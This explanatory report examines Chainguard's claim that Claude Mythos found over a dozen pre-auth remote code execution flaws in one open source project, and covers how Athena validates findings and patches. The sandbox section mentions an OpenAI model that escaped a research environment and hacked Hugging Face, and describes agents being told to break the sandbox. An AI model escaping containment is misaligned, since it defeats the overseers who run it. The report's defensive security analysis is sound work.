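# Chainguard's report of a dozen serious flaws found in one open source project in six hours with Claude Mythos

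## What are Chainguard, Athena and Mythos, and what is a pre-authentication remote code execution flaw?

Chainguard is an American company that sells secured builds of open source software. In a post on 15 September 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos, a restricted AI model made by Anthropic, had found more than a dozen flaws in a single open source project in six hours. Most of them would let an attacker run code on someone else's machine without logging in. Chainguard's Athena system validated the flaws. The Hacker News, a security news site, republished the post on 6 November as *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026).

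Mythos is an AI model. Athena is the name of both a coalition of organizations and the platform they share. Chainguard leads Athena and ran Mythos on the open source project.

### How one flaw reaches many organizations

Open source software is software whose source code, the text that programmers write, is public and free to reuse, and programmers reuse it all the time. Someone writing a program for a hospital will rarely write new code to play video or encrypt a connection. They will use a library, a ready-made piece of code that does one job, and that library usually uses other libraries. Each borrowed piece is called a dependency. In *The next circle of security hell*, Górny (2026) writes as a packager, someone who prepares other people's software for distribution, and describes complex trees of dependencies in which every branch needs maintenance.

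FFmpeg, for example, is an open source project for encoding and decoding video. Innumerable pieces of software use it, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). A flaw in FFmpeg therefore affects every program that relies on the faulty part, until somebody installs a repaired version. Many of the organizations affected will not know that they run FFmpeg.

Very different organizations depend on the same open source code. Chainguard's *The industry coalition to protect open source software from AI attacks* points out that the biggest banks run the same dependencies as a rural water plant, or a small hospital where one employee looks after all the computers and nobody works on security. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that supports open source development, adds power grids, telecoms, governments and AI labs to the list. Help Net Security's *The Chainguard Athena coalition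 already shipped 2,000 patches* notes that one or two volunteers often maintain the underlying code. Security people call the original project and its maintainers "upstream". A fix made upstream doesn't protect the water plant until the plant or one of its suppliers installs it.

### The vocabulary of flaws

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that an attacker can use to make it do something its owner did not allow. Most bugs are not vulnerabilities, but the distinction is not always clear. Górny gives the example of bugs that only make a program very slow. Whether they count as vulnerabilities depends on how an attacker could reach them, which depends on how people use the software. This is one reason to distinguish a finding, which is a report of a suspected flaw, from a validated flaw, which is a finding that has passed some check that it is real. A finding can also turn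 out to be false, a duplicate, or something the maintainers fixed years ago.

Anthropic defines a zero-day as a flaw that the software's developers did not previously know about. People also use the word for a known flaw with no public fix yet, and in both cases defenders have no patch to install.

Once a flaw is public, it normally gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a numbered entry in the shared catalogue of known flaws. Most scanning tools compare the software on a machine with that catalogue. Chainguard stresses in the post that The Hacker News republished that if nobody filed a CVE for a flaw, a scanner gives no warning, however many machines still run the faulty version.

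Flaws also get a severity rating, usually on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10, with "high" starting at 7 and "critical" at 9. The score depends on how an attacker can reach the flaw, whether they need an account, whether a victim has to do something such as open a file, and how much damage follows. It is a rough guide and can be too high or too low. Górny complains of CVEs with absurdly high scores, which maintainers then have to deal with because users' scanners flag them. Chainguard's *Expanding Athena* warns that AI models can chain several low- and medium-rated bugs into one serious attack that no single score reflects.

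An embargo is a period in which the people who know about a flaw keep it secret while they prepare a fix. Attackers as well as defenders can use an announcement to find the flaw, so the fix is usually prepared first. Chainguard sends its most dangerous findings under embargo to Akrites, the Linux Foundation's shared process for reporting flaws to maintainers.

### Why a flaw that needs no login is so bad

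A hypothetical veterinary clinic accepts bookings online. The booking program runs on a server, a computer that stays on and answers requests from other computers. Anyone can open the booking page, but only staff have the passwords needed to see the pet owners' addresses, their payments and the treatment notes.

Suppose the booking program has a bug that lets one receptionist read another's private notes. The clinic should fix it, but an attacker would have to be a receptionist, or steal a receptionist's password, to use it. Now suppose a stranger can crash the booking page by sending it a malformed request. The clinic loses a morning's bookings and somebody has to restart the machine, but the records are still there.

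Now suppose a stranger can send a request that makes the server run the stranger's own program. The stranger can then do roughly whatever the booking program could do, including copying or changing the records, or scrambling them and asking for money. The stranger may also be able to reach the other computers in the building through the server. The attack doesn't require anyone at the clinic to click on anything or give away a password, so staff training would not prevent it. If the booking program is open source, other clinics run it too, and the stranger can automatically try the same request on all of them.

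That last mistake is a pre-authentication remote code execution flaw. Remote code execution, or RCE, means attackers can run their own code on a machine over a network. Authentication is the step in which users prove who they are, usually with a password. Attackers can exploit a pre-authentication, or "pre-auth", flaw without logging in or having an account. A typical flaw of this kind scores 9.8 on the CVSS scale.

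Either property can occur without the other, as two findings that Anthropic published in April 2026 show. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker with no account crash any machine running it just by connecting, but do nothing more. Mythos also chained several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, to gain complete control of a machine, but it needed ordinary user access to start. A pre-auth RCE requires no existing access and lets the attacker run their own code on the machine.

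Chainguard also uses a weaker label in its figures, "network reachable", which it says means that attackers can access and trigger a flaw at the network level. In July 2026 the company put 86% of the flaws that members had submitted to Athena in this class. Exploiting such a flaw may still require a password, or may only slow the machine down. The danger of a pre-auth RCE also depends on where the software runs. If most users keep it on an internal network, an attacker has to get into that network first.

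### Chainguard

Chainguard says it is based in Kirkland, Washington. Its co-founders include Dan Lorenc, the chief executive, and Matt Moore, the chief technology officer, who worked on open source container security at Google. According to Software Engineering Daily (2026), the company started with hardened container images and now also offers software libraries, virtual machine images, and skills for AI agents. A container image packages a program with everything it needs to run, and hardening it means removing or repairing the parts an attacker might use.

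Chainguard takes public source code, third-party libraries and the tools that turn code into working programs, and rebuilds them in what it calls a factory. Customers get the finished builds and put their own software on top. Chainguard says in *The trusted source for open source* that its catalogue has more than 3,000 projects and two million library versions. Its customers include OpenAI, Snowflake and the defense company Anduril.

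Chainguard stands to profit if its September report makes buyers worry about flaws that AI can find, because it advertises its builds as ones "that prevent AI attacks". That makes it important to know who else has checked the report, though it isn't evidence that the report is wrong.

### Athena

Chainguard (2026) announced Athena on 15 June 2026. The founding members besides Chainguard were the banks BNY and JPMorganChase, the networking companies Cisco and Cloudflare, the container company Docker, the security firms Corridor and DepthFirst, and three services firms, Kyndryl, LTM and PwC. More than two dozen organizations were taking part at launch.

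Some Athena members look for flaws with whatever AI models they have access to and send their findings to the shared platform, so Athena, which is not itself a model, does not compete with Mythos. Members that carry a large share of internet traffic, such as Cloudflare, can block attacks on a flaw before the affected organizations install a fix. Security vendors add ways to detect those attacks, and the services firms help clients install fixes.

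The coalition responds to a problem that became acute in the spring of 2026. Maintainers had complained for a year about worthless AI-written reports, and the curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, had ended its paid bug bounty in January because of them. Then the reports got better, which in some ways made the problem worse. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation dates the change to the release of Mythos Preview and similar programs at OpenAI, as quoted in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026). The OpenSSL team, whose software many programs use for encryption, went from receiving about nine security messages a month to roughly 70. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different researchers were running the same AI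 tools and reporting the same flaws.

Pooling findings is meant to prevent that duplication. It also serves organizations that can find flaws but not fix them. Quincy Castro, Chainguard's security chief, told Poireault that banks had come to the company because their AI models were finding vulnerabilities the banks were not equipped to fix. Athena was one of at least five such efforts that companies and foundations announced within about two months.

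At launch, Chainguard said Athena had received more than 20,000 findings, and reported over 2,000 patches across 500 projects. Three weeks later, the number of findings had passed 40,000, with 42% rated critical or high. Chainguard called these "vulnerabilities" in July and "findings" in September. "Findings" is the safer word, because the number of submissions from members doesn't show how many are real vulnerabilities.

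### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Claude is Anthropic's family of AI models, and Mythos is the line within it that the company restricts because of its hacking ability. Anthropic describes the original Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model whose skill at finding and exploiting software flaws comes from its skill at coding and reasoning. The company judged that such models can now do this better than all but the most skilled humans.

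Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give selected organizations access to the model for defensive work before attackers had anything similar. Eleven outside partners joined at the start, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. On 2 June, it extended the program to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Cisco and JPMorganChase belong to both Glasswing and Athena.

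The model changed several times during 2026:

- On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview together with Project Glasswing.
- On 9 June it released Mythos 5 to selected partners. The same day it released Fable 5, which Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes as the first model of this class for the general public. Days later a US government directive suspended access to both models, which Anthropic afterwards restored.
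- On 1 September Mythos 5.1 followed, again with limited access, as AWS (2026) announced.
- On 9 November came Mythos 5.2, for authorized organizations only.

Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone may use Fable because it has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. When those safeguards flag a request, a less capable model often answers instead.

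Chainguard published its account of the six-hour run on 15 September, eight weeks before Mythos 5.2 came out, so the run presumably used Mythos 5.1 or an older version. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% on a test called CVE Rediscovery, while Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3%. The route to access has also changed. On 6 October Anthropic said that Glasswing members would move into its Cyber Verification Program, to which security teams can apply.

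### Who does what

Mythos, the model, reads a project's code and reports what look like flaws. Athena takes in findings from any leading model, merges the duplicates, works out when each flaw entered the code and whether the newest version still has it, and then handles the fix and the disclosure. So you can't tell which model found a flaw just from knowing that it came through Athena.

Athena's original design had different organizations find and validate flaws. A bank, for example, might run the model and send its findings to a platform that Chainguard operates. By September, Chainguard had itself joined Project Glasswing and begun looking for flaws. In the six-hour run, Chainguard both ran Mythos on the code and operated the system that validated the results.

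## What exactly did Chainguard report, and what is not known about the run?

The figures for the six-hour run come from a one-sentence summary that The Hacker News attached to the republished article. According to that summary, Athena confirmed "over a dozen flaws, mostly pre-auth RCEs" in a single project in the six hours that Mythos was running. Chainguard's full post may include some of the details missing from the summary, so their absence there doesn't mean that the company withheld them.

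### The claim, part by part

"Over a dozen" flaws, "mostly" pre-auth RCEs, means at least thirteen flaws, including at least seven pre-auth RCEs. Even seven would be a lot for one project, since a single pre-auth RCE in widely used software is usually reason enough for an emergency release. The remaining flaws could be much less severe.

The number of flaws depends on how they are counted. If programmers have copied the same faulty passage into five places, one team will count one flaw and another will count five. On its Athena page, Chainguard says that it addresses findings in batches across a whole library to harden the library against entire classes of issues, which suggests that flaws often come in related groups. Thirteen flaws with two underlying causes would be a less impressive result than thirteen unrelated ones, though just as dangerous to anyone running the software.

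The six hours are probably clock time, so the total work could be that of one copy of Mythos or of hundreds running in parallel. They may also leave out preparation, such as getting the project to build and writing the model's instructions. Read literally, the summary includes validation in the six hours. In that case software must have done most of the checking, because one person checking all thirteen flaws would have had less than half an hour for each. It is just as possible that Mythos produced the findings in six hours and people spent days confirming them.

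"One open source project" is also a little ambiguous, because a project contains other people's code. In *No, not RSA-2048*, a 3 December post about a different scan, Chainguard says it repeatedly finds flaws in third-party dependencies of the programs it set out to examine. If that happened here, the flaws could affect many programs besides the one Chainguard scanned.

Finally, the summary doesn't specify which versions of the project have the flaws. A big share of the flaws Athena receives affect only old versions, because the models scan the software that organizations have deployed. The September post distinguishes these from "live pre-auth RCEs", which presumably means flaws that are still in the newest version. It matters whether all the RCEs from the six-hour run are live, because users can avoid an old flaw by upgrading.

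### When the run took place

Chainguard's Athena page dates the post to 15 September 2026, and the text fits that date. The post mentions an essay that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published "on Saturday", and it refers to 28 September, the day Chainguard published "Athena's disclosures begin", as still to come. The run therefore happened before the middle of September. It probably happened no earlier than the summer, because the post describes a summer spent looking at what the models find and presents Chainguard's entry into Project Glasswing as news.

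The Hacker News republished the post on 6 November, 52 days later, with the September dates unchanged. Someone who first saw it then could easily mistake the run for a new result, or credit it to Mythos 5.2, which came out three days later. The article carries The Hacker News's byline, but Chainguard wrote the text, so it isn't a second source for the claim.

### What kind of document the post is

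The post is a first-person status report with three announcements. Chainguard would begin disclosing Athena's findings, starting with about fifty low-risk ones. It had joined Project Glasswing and was now finding vulnerabilities itself. It had also built infrastructure for both jobs and planned to open it to others. The author opens with an argument about the pace of AI development and admits to being more worried than in May.

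The six-hour run most likely belongs to the second announcement, where the author promises to show what finding vulnerabilities "looks like". It is therefore probably an illustration in a company update, which can't fairly be expected to describe its methods as a research paper would. The result doesn't measure how well Mythos performs on open source projects in general.

### What a reader would need to judge the claim

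The project's name would help most, because outsiders could then see how large the code is, how many people use it, and how carefully others had already searched it for flaws. Thirteen flaws in a heavily tested web server would be much more surprising than thirteen in a neglected package with few users.

Some published results do name the project. A developer known as pancake maintains radare2, a toolkit for analyzing programs, almost alone and as a hobby. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026) recounts that Anthropic sent 372 reports after a Mythos scan of the project, which has more than a million lines of code. Each report included steps to reproduce the problem, and pancake could test them all and spotted no false positives. This evidence differs from Chainguard's summary because the person judging the findings maintains the code and has nothing to sell.

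How Chainguard chose the project also matters, and the summary contains no count of other runs. Thirteen flaws would be a striking rate if Mythos scanned only this project, but if Chainguard scanned forty and wrote about the worst, the result would mainly show that some projects are in a bad state. Companies naturally pick vivid examples for blog posts, so it seems safer to treat the six-hour run as one of the better results than as a typical one.

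The model version is also uncertain. Mythos 5.1 had been available for only two weeks when the post appeared, so Chainguard could just as well have used Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5 in July. If Chainguard used an older version, current models are presumably better at this kind of task than its result suggests.

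The number of raw findings, meaning everything Mythos flagged before anyone checked it, is also unknown. If thirteen of fifteen findings were validated, the model would be nearly always right, whereas thirteen out of five hundred would mean that people had to sort through many false findings or that most findings were still unchecked. Anthropic has had a large backlog of its own. According to its *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), six months of scanning important projects produced over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, and people had reviewed only about 6,000 of them by hand.

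An unreviewed finding may well be real, so the difference between raw and validated numbers is not a false positive rate. In its first update on Glasswing, Anthropic says the numbers drop steeply from each stage to the next because verification and repair require human effort. Athena's page now shows 21,175 "validated zero days", roughly half of the more than 40,000 findings that Chainguard had reported by September. The other half could be false, duplicates, or unchecked, and the page has no breakdown by run or by model. Calculating how often Mythos was wrong in the six-hour run would require knowing how many of its findings reviewers examined and rejected.

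In a run like this, people choose the target, prepare it, write the instructions, perhaps steer the model while it works, and review its findings. The software around the model matters too. In the radare2 case, pancake thinks a detailed prompt helped Mythos reach some obscure parts of the code, and gives a lot of the credit to Anthropic's private scanning system because it builds the program, runs it and verifies the findings. Chainguard's six-hour run may likewise have depended on a good deal of the company's own engineering. If so, others with access to Mythos would find the result harder to repeat than if the model had done nearly everything.

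If we knew the cost, we could judge whether such scans are practical for a project without much money. We can infer very little about it from the six-hour running time, because it depends on how many copies of the model ran and how much text they read and wrote. A full figure would also include the time of the people who prepared the run and checked the results.

"Pre-auth RCE" gives a fair idea of severity, but a proper score would also depend on whether the vulnerable feature is on by default, whether people normally expose the software to the internet, and whether Athena showed that an attacker could run code. The last point matters because only some flaws that crash a program also let an attacker run code. It is also unclear whether Chainguard's label came from Mythos, from Athena's software or from an engineer. Anthropic and the security firms it works with reproduce each issue and reassess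 its severity themselves, so the model's rating isn't final.

The maintainers' response would be the best evidence, because they know how people use their software and can tell whether a supposed flaw is behavior they intended. A fix with a public advisory would let everyone else examine the claim. Entries in the CVE catalogue may be less informative than usual. On 22 September, a week after the post, Chainguard (2026) announced that it had become a CVE Numbering Authority, which can assign CVE numbers itself. If Chainguard issues the numbers for these flaws, the entries will make the details public, but they won't by themselves show that anyone outside the company agrees that the flaws are real.

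### Chainguard Harness

On 14 October, four weeks after the post, Chainguard (2026) announced Chainguard Harness, a product that does this kind of work for customers, using leading AI models to find flaws and prepare fixes. A harness is software that gives an AI model tools and a place to work, and collects its results. The company advertises the product with the phrase "No Model Access Required", which is a strong selling point when the most capable model is available only to selected organizations.

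Chainguard describes the process in its December post. Harness builds an open source project from source inside small virtual machines with no internet access or stored passwords. The AI model then probes the running software. Harness replays every candidate finding in a fresh machine to see whether it happens again, and a security engineer reviews the confirmed ones before anybody contacts the maintainers.

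Chainguard had promised in its September post to open up its infrastructure, so Harness may well be a commercial version of all or part of it. Chainguard might have used an early version for the six-hour run. But the December description can't fill the gaps in the September claim, because the company may have added the replay or the human review in the meantime.

Six days before Harness arrived, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which uses its strongest models to regularly scan open source projects that sign up, for free. Maintainers who use OSS Scanner have to review the reports and write the fixes themselves, whereas Chainguard promises in its headline "proven" vulnerabilities and fixes that are ready to merge.

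### Commercial interest and the embargo

The claim of more than a dozen serious flaws in six hours is very good advertising for Harness, and it may also help sell hardened builds. Harness had been on offer for three weeks by the time The Hacker News republished the post.

Inventing the result would put Chainguard's reputation at risk, though, because it shares information about flaws and patches with partner companies before disclosure and hands fixes to Akrites, and these recipients can check its claims. A more realistic worry is that Chainguard chose to report an unusually productive run, which could make the result seem more typical than it is even if the summary is accurate.

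Chainguard's decision not to name the project is consistent with responsible disclosure. Naming it in September would have shown every attacker with a capable model where to look, and even the type of software or the programming language could have narrowed the search. Any responsible researcher who found unpatched flaws that let attackers run code remotely without logging in would withhold the project's name, the technical details and the maintainers' reaction until a fix was out.

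But an embargo doesn't explain every possible omission. Chainguard could, without helping an attacker, publish the model version, the cost, the number of raw findings, the share that proved false, the hours of human work and the number of other projects it scanned. If the full post also omits these details, it is for some reason other than secrecy, perhaps that its author was writing for a general audience.

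In October, the PHP Foundation, which supports the programming language behind many websites, accused Chainguard of breaking an embargo ahead of emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws, as Gooding (2026) reports in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*. Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, replied that reports of attacks justified shipping the fixes early. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports don't hold up and that shipping early was the wrong decision. The dispute doesn't indicate which project was in the six-hour run, since Athena had findings in more than 500 projects by then. It does show that a company that sells early protection can face pressure to release a fix before everyone else is ready.

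The December post is a better guide to what Chainguard publishes once a flaw no longer needs to be kept secret. In it, Chainguard explains a flaw in Sigstore, a system that developers use to sign open source software. Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November, the maintainers shipped fixes in three programming languages the same day, and a public advisory followed. The company says it regularly publishes Harness findings in this way as fixes become available. A similar account of the six-hour run would include the project's name and the maintainers' response, but would be less likely to include the cost or the number of false positives.

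## How does Athena check that a flaw is real and that a fix works?

Two posts by Chainguard's engineers, both in the series *This Shit is Hard*, describe the system. In the first, published on 29 July 2026, Moore explains how the company isolates the machines where the work happens. The second, from 17 August, explains how AI agents (models that can run commands and edit files) write a fix for a flaw nobody has fixed before, and how Chainguard decides whether to trust that fix.

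Both posts are about patching, and neither covers the six-hour run, which Chainguard described four weeks later. The system existed by then, so the company may well have used it on the run's findings. Only the September post can show whether it did, because the summary published by The Hacker News gives no detail beyond the word "validated".

"Validated" can cover several kinds of check. In the August post, patching starts with a "validated, exploitable vulnerability", so somebody has already checked the finding before the steps below begin. The page for Chainguard's *Athena* describes members' submissions as "vetted", which suggests that the bank or security firm submitting a finding often does this first check.

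### A fix with nothing to compare it to

Chainguard points out that people use "patching" for three different jobs. The first is installing a repaired version of a library, if one exists. The second is backporting, in which an engineer adapts the maintainers' change to an older version because they have repaired only the newest one. Backporting can be hard, but someone who knows the code has already decided what "correct" means. For its ordinary backports, Chainguard accepts only changes that the maintainers have merged into their project.

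The third job is writing the fix from scratch, which Chainguard says the overwhelming majority of Athena's findings need. In the September post, a big share of the findings affect only old versions. Those findings can still need a new fix if the maintainers rewrote the faulty code years ago without knowing about the flaw, because then the newest version is safe but contains no small repair to copy.

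According to Chainguard, getting a model to write a plausible fix is trivial, but it is hard to check whether the fix is right when the company doesn't own the code, the flaw is still secret, and the maintainers haven't reviewed anything.

### The order of the checks

For each flaw and each version of the software, the process runs roughly like this:

1. The agents work out whether anyone can repair the flaw in this version at all. Some repairs need changes that an old version can't support.
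2. They run the project's own test suite, the automatic checks that its developers wrote, on the untouched code and record the results.
3. They write an exploit test, a small program that uses the flaw, and show that it does real harm to the unpatched software.
4. They write the fix.
5. They run the same exploit test on the patched software, where it must fail.
6. They run the project's test suite again. If a test fails that passed before, Chainguard doesn't ship the patch.

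The exploit test must come before the fix, and the first run of the test suite must come before any change to the code. The agents can do steps 2 and 3 in either order.

A patch for this year's version of the software often won't apply to one from two years ago, because line numbers and surrounding code change between releases. Chainguard therefore adapts the patch and repeats the checks on every older version it supports. It then rebuilds the software from source. If a security patch doesn't apply cleanly, the build stops instead of only giving a warning, because a customer could otherwise end up with a package that looks repaired but isn't.

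### Why the exploit test comes before the fix

Suppose one receptionist at the veterinary clinic can read another's private notes. A programmer removes the link to those notes from the booking program, then writes a test to confirm that the link is gone. The test passes even though a receptionist who bookmarked the notes last week can still open them, because the programmer forgot to test whether other receptionists could still read the notes.

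If the programmer had written the test before the repair, the obvious thing to check would have been whether one receptionist can get hold of another's notes. Removing the link wouldn't have been enough to pass that test. Chainguard gives the same reason for writing the test before the patch, which is that a test written afterward might only prove that the patch does what it does.

Running the test on the unpatched software also checks the finding. If the agents can't produce any harm there, either the finding is wrong or they haven't written a working test, and in both cases they have nothing to measure a fix against. If they do produce harm, they can run the same test again with only the patch added, so if the harm stops, they know the patch stopped it.

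However, a test written early doesn't cover more than one written late. If the original finding mentions only the ordinary page, but the receptionist can also get the notes through the clinic's print page, the test will probably miss the print page.

Athena's evidence that a flaw is real is stronger than its evidence that a fix works. One successful demonstration proves that a flaw can cause harm in that setup. A failed demonstration on the patched software proves only that this particular attempt no longer works, and others may still succeed. The September claim is that the flaws exist, so it has the stronger kind of evidence if the run did use exploit tests.

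### AI judges instead of fixed rules

Chainguard first tried to control the agents with fixed rules, written as ordinary code that checked the output of each stage. A hypothetical rule against patches longer than fifty lines would reject a good patch that also tidies up formatting, and accept a three-line patch that leaves the flaw unfixed. Chainguard found that its real rules had both problems, failing on harmless variation and missing what mattered.

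Athena now relies mainly on what Chainguard calls adversarial review. Everything the agents produce, including the exploit test, must withstand an attempt to find faults in it before it moves to the next step. AI judges do most of this review, and fixed rules still play a small part. The judges can't overrule the tests, so a patch is rejected if the exploit test works against it, even if every judge approves. When the system can't confidently resolve something, it stops and asks a person. Chainguard says it constantly adjusts the threshold for asking.

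The AI judges may miss the same errors as the AI agents whose work they judge. If no judge notices that a patch is wrong, nothing looks unclear, so nothing prompts the system to call a person. The August post contains no figures on how often the judges approve a bad patch or how often people step in. Chainguard had reported more than 2,000 patches by then, so even a 5% error rate would mean about a hundred bad fixes.

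### Why a dozen flaws in one project are one job

Chainguard compares fixing several flaws in one package to playing Jenga, because one patch may open a way around another. Two patches may also need to change the same lines, or a new patch may bring back a flaw that an earlier one had fixed.

With thirteen flaws, there are 78 pairs of fixes that could interfere. If the agents wrote thirteen patches separately, each might pass its own exploit test on the original code, but the combination could still be unsafe. Chainguard therefore collects the flaws it intends to fix in a package first, then patches them in a single pass. This lets the agents notice conflicts as they write the patches.

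If the flaws from the six-hour run have related causes, the method has another advantage, because a programmer who sees them together is more likely to repair the cause than to block thirteen symptoms. Chainguard aims for a package that "comes back quiet" on the next scan, whatever model somebody uses. It can't guarantee this, because nobody can test a package against models that don't exist yet.

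Fixing flaws in batches probably has drawbacks too. A reviewer has to understand a larger change, and one flaw that is hard to fix could delay the fixes for the other twelve unless Chainguard leaves it out. A serious flaw found after the batch is finished could also force the agents to redo some of the work. So even if Mythos needed only six hours to find the flaws, fixing them could take much longer.

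### The sandbox

Once the agents have written an exploit test, Chainguard has a working attack on software that many organizations may be running. It also runs a lot of code it has no reason to trust, because attackers regularly compromise open source projects, including ones Chainguard builds every day. Moore writes that the company treats everything it runs in these environments as if it were malware. The engineers assume something will go wrong and limit what it could reach.

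Athena uses a microVM, a small and usually short-lived virtual machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs on a real one but has its own operating system. Containers, the more common way of separating programs, share the core of the real computer's operating system, and Moore doesn't regard them as a security boundary. Chainguard had already isolated its ordinary software builds in virtual machines, and it turned that isolation into a component that other teams could use. It then tightened the network controls for Athena, because the earlier workloads had involved nothing confidential.

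Each patching job runs in its own microVM, where the agent has only one tool, a narrow way of running commands. The machine can connect only to package registries, the public sites where programmers download libraries. The first attempt to connect to anything else destroys the machine. The network controls are outside the microVM, so code inside can't change them, and a recorder logs every attempted connection. Passwords and long-lived keys also stay outside. When the job ends, the disk and temporary keys are deleted with the machine, so an attacker who planted something in one job couldn't use it in the next.

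Containment matters because a model that is good at hacking software may also be good at escaping the environment it runs in. Moore mentions an OpenAI model that escaped a research environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

Chainguard also attacks the sandbox, partly by telling AI agents to break it. Moore reports dozens of weaknesses, all since repaired. For each one, the engineers first wrote a test that failed, then made the repair, and kept the test so that the weakness couldn't return unnoticed. Athena works in much the same way, but here Chainguard's engineers know the code because they wrote it.

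### What a successful exploit test leaves open

An exploit test shows harm only in the setup tested, and real installations may be configured differently. For a pre-auth RCE, a convincing test would start without an account on a normally configured copy of the program and end with the attacker's code running. The August post calls for "real harm" but doesn't define it further, so a test that only crashed the program might also pass.

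Severity is partly a matter of judgment, and maintainers may disagree with the finder. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that curl's maintainers declined to accept 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's OSS Scanner as vulnerabilities. A report can describe real behavior that doesn't count as a vulnerability, for instance if the program is supposed to behave that way or if the attacker would already need full control of the machine.

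An exploit test can't show that a flaw is new either, because it works equally well on a flaw that others have already reported. Athena merges duplicates, which helps, but only among the reports it has, and maintainers may have received others privately. Duplicates are common enough to matter. VulnCheck counted about 1,650 among the findings that Anthropic had reported by November.

The check can also miss real flaws. Some are hard to trigger reliably, and others appear only when several programs run together. If the agents fail to write a working test for one of these, Athena may set aside a flaw that a patient attacker could still use. A project may therefore have more flaws than the number that pass the check.

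### The 1Password study

The best-known attempt to measure how often AI-written fixes look right but turn out to be wrong comes from 1Password, which makes a password manager. In August 2026 its new research team published *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, and revised it in October. The acronym stands for "Fix-Like Artifacts With Embedded Defects".

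The researchers chose six serious flaws in open source software, five with CVE numbers and one with a GitHub advisory. All became public between 26 March and 12 May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. The researchers also picked difficult flaws, where each official fix changed several files, functions or paths through the code.

| Software | What it is | What the flaw allowed | CVSS |
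|---|---|---|---|
| Google Chrome | Web browser | Escape from the browser's own sandbox, if the user does something first | 8.3 |
| Spring AI | Toolkit for adding AI to Java programs | Remote code execution without a login | 9.8 |
| Linux kernel ("Copy Fail") | Core of an operating system | More power for someone who already has access | 7.8 |
| Apache ActiveMQ | System for passing messages between programs | Remote code execution with a login | 8.8 |
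| Exim | Mail server | Remote code execution without a login | 9.8 |
| Gemini CLI | Google's AI tool for the command line | Code execution through instructions hidden in text that the AI reads | 10.0 |

The Spring AI and Exim flaws are of the same kind as most of those in Chainguard's six-hour run.

ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the patches, both with the special access that their makers give to security teams. Mierczuk and colleagues ran each model in three modes: a single attempt, a mode in which it could check its patch with a validator and try again, and free exploration. They combined these modes with nine prompts per flaw, some of which contained wrong information, and repeated every combination twenty times. That made 540 patches per model and flaw, or 6,480 in all. They excluded 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have looked up the official fix.

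1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results for the remaining 6,080:

- 26.0% fixed the flaw and did no other damage.
- 20.1% fixed the flaw but wrongly changed how the program behaves, for example by rejecting valid input.
- 53.9% left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both.

Nearly all of the last group were incomplete repairs. According to TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*, 49.3% of all patches left at least one way to exploit the flaw, 2.3% fixed the flaw but added a new one, and 2.2% left the flaw exploitable and also added a new one.

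Carefully checked, correct guidance raised the rate of clean fixes only to 31%, and wrong guidance lowered it to 15%. More than a third of the patches that counted as fixing the flaw were fragile, meaning they blocked the route to the dangerous code but left it in place. In eSecurityPlanet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, Hoodlet puts the share left after excluding fragile patches at about 17%. This is probably a share of all patches, since removing a third of 26% leaves roughly 17%.

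### How far to trust the 26%

The study has serious weaknesses. AI models graded the patches. The model that wrote a patch scored it in a fresh session, the other model also scored it, and the researchers averaged the two scores. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a very hostile blog post, highlights the paper's own finding that the automatic grades matched the researchers' review only 65.9% of the time.

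The worst case was the Linux flaw. The maintainers' first official fix contained a small bug, which they corrected in the next change, but the graders used the faulty version as their answer key. According to the paper's figures, as cited by flyingpenguin, 248 of 783 patches for this flaw had the same bug, and the graders caught it in only 24 of them. The missed bugs made the models look better than they were.

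Other problems made them look worse. Wheeler, in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, summarizes a review by the security firm Trail of Bits, which found that some prompts included instructions to apply the wrong fix or not to test anything, and that the researchers never used the highest reasoning settings. Trail of Bits also calculated that 86% of the patches it counted blocked the exploit supplied with the flaw, though it agreed that blocking one exploit is not a full repair.

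Trail of Bits has a stake in this, as Hussain (2026) explains in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*. It was OpenAI's partner in a patching project that the FLAWED paper criticizes, and the paper's authors used to work there. Hussain, also a former employee, has separate complaints about the paper, including arithmetic errors and its claim that very little earlier research existed.

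It would therefore be unwise to rely on the exact figure of 26%, and the models were not of the Mythos class. But two better-designed studies also found that many fixes that look right are wrong. Wheeler reports that the best AI agent solved 59% of the tasks on PatchBench, a set of 213 tasks in the programming languages C and C++, and that 67 of the tasks were not solved by any agent.

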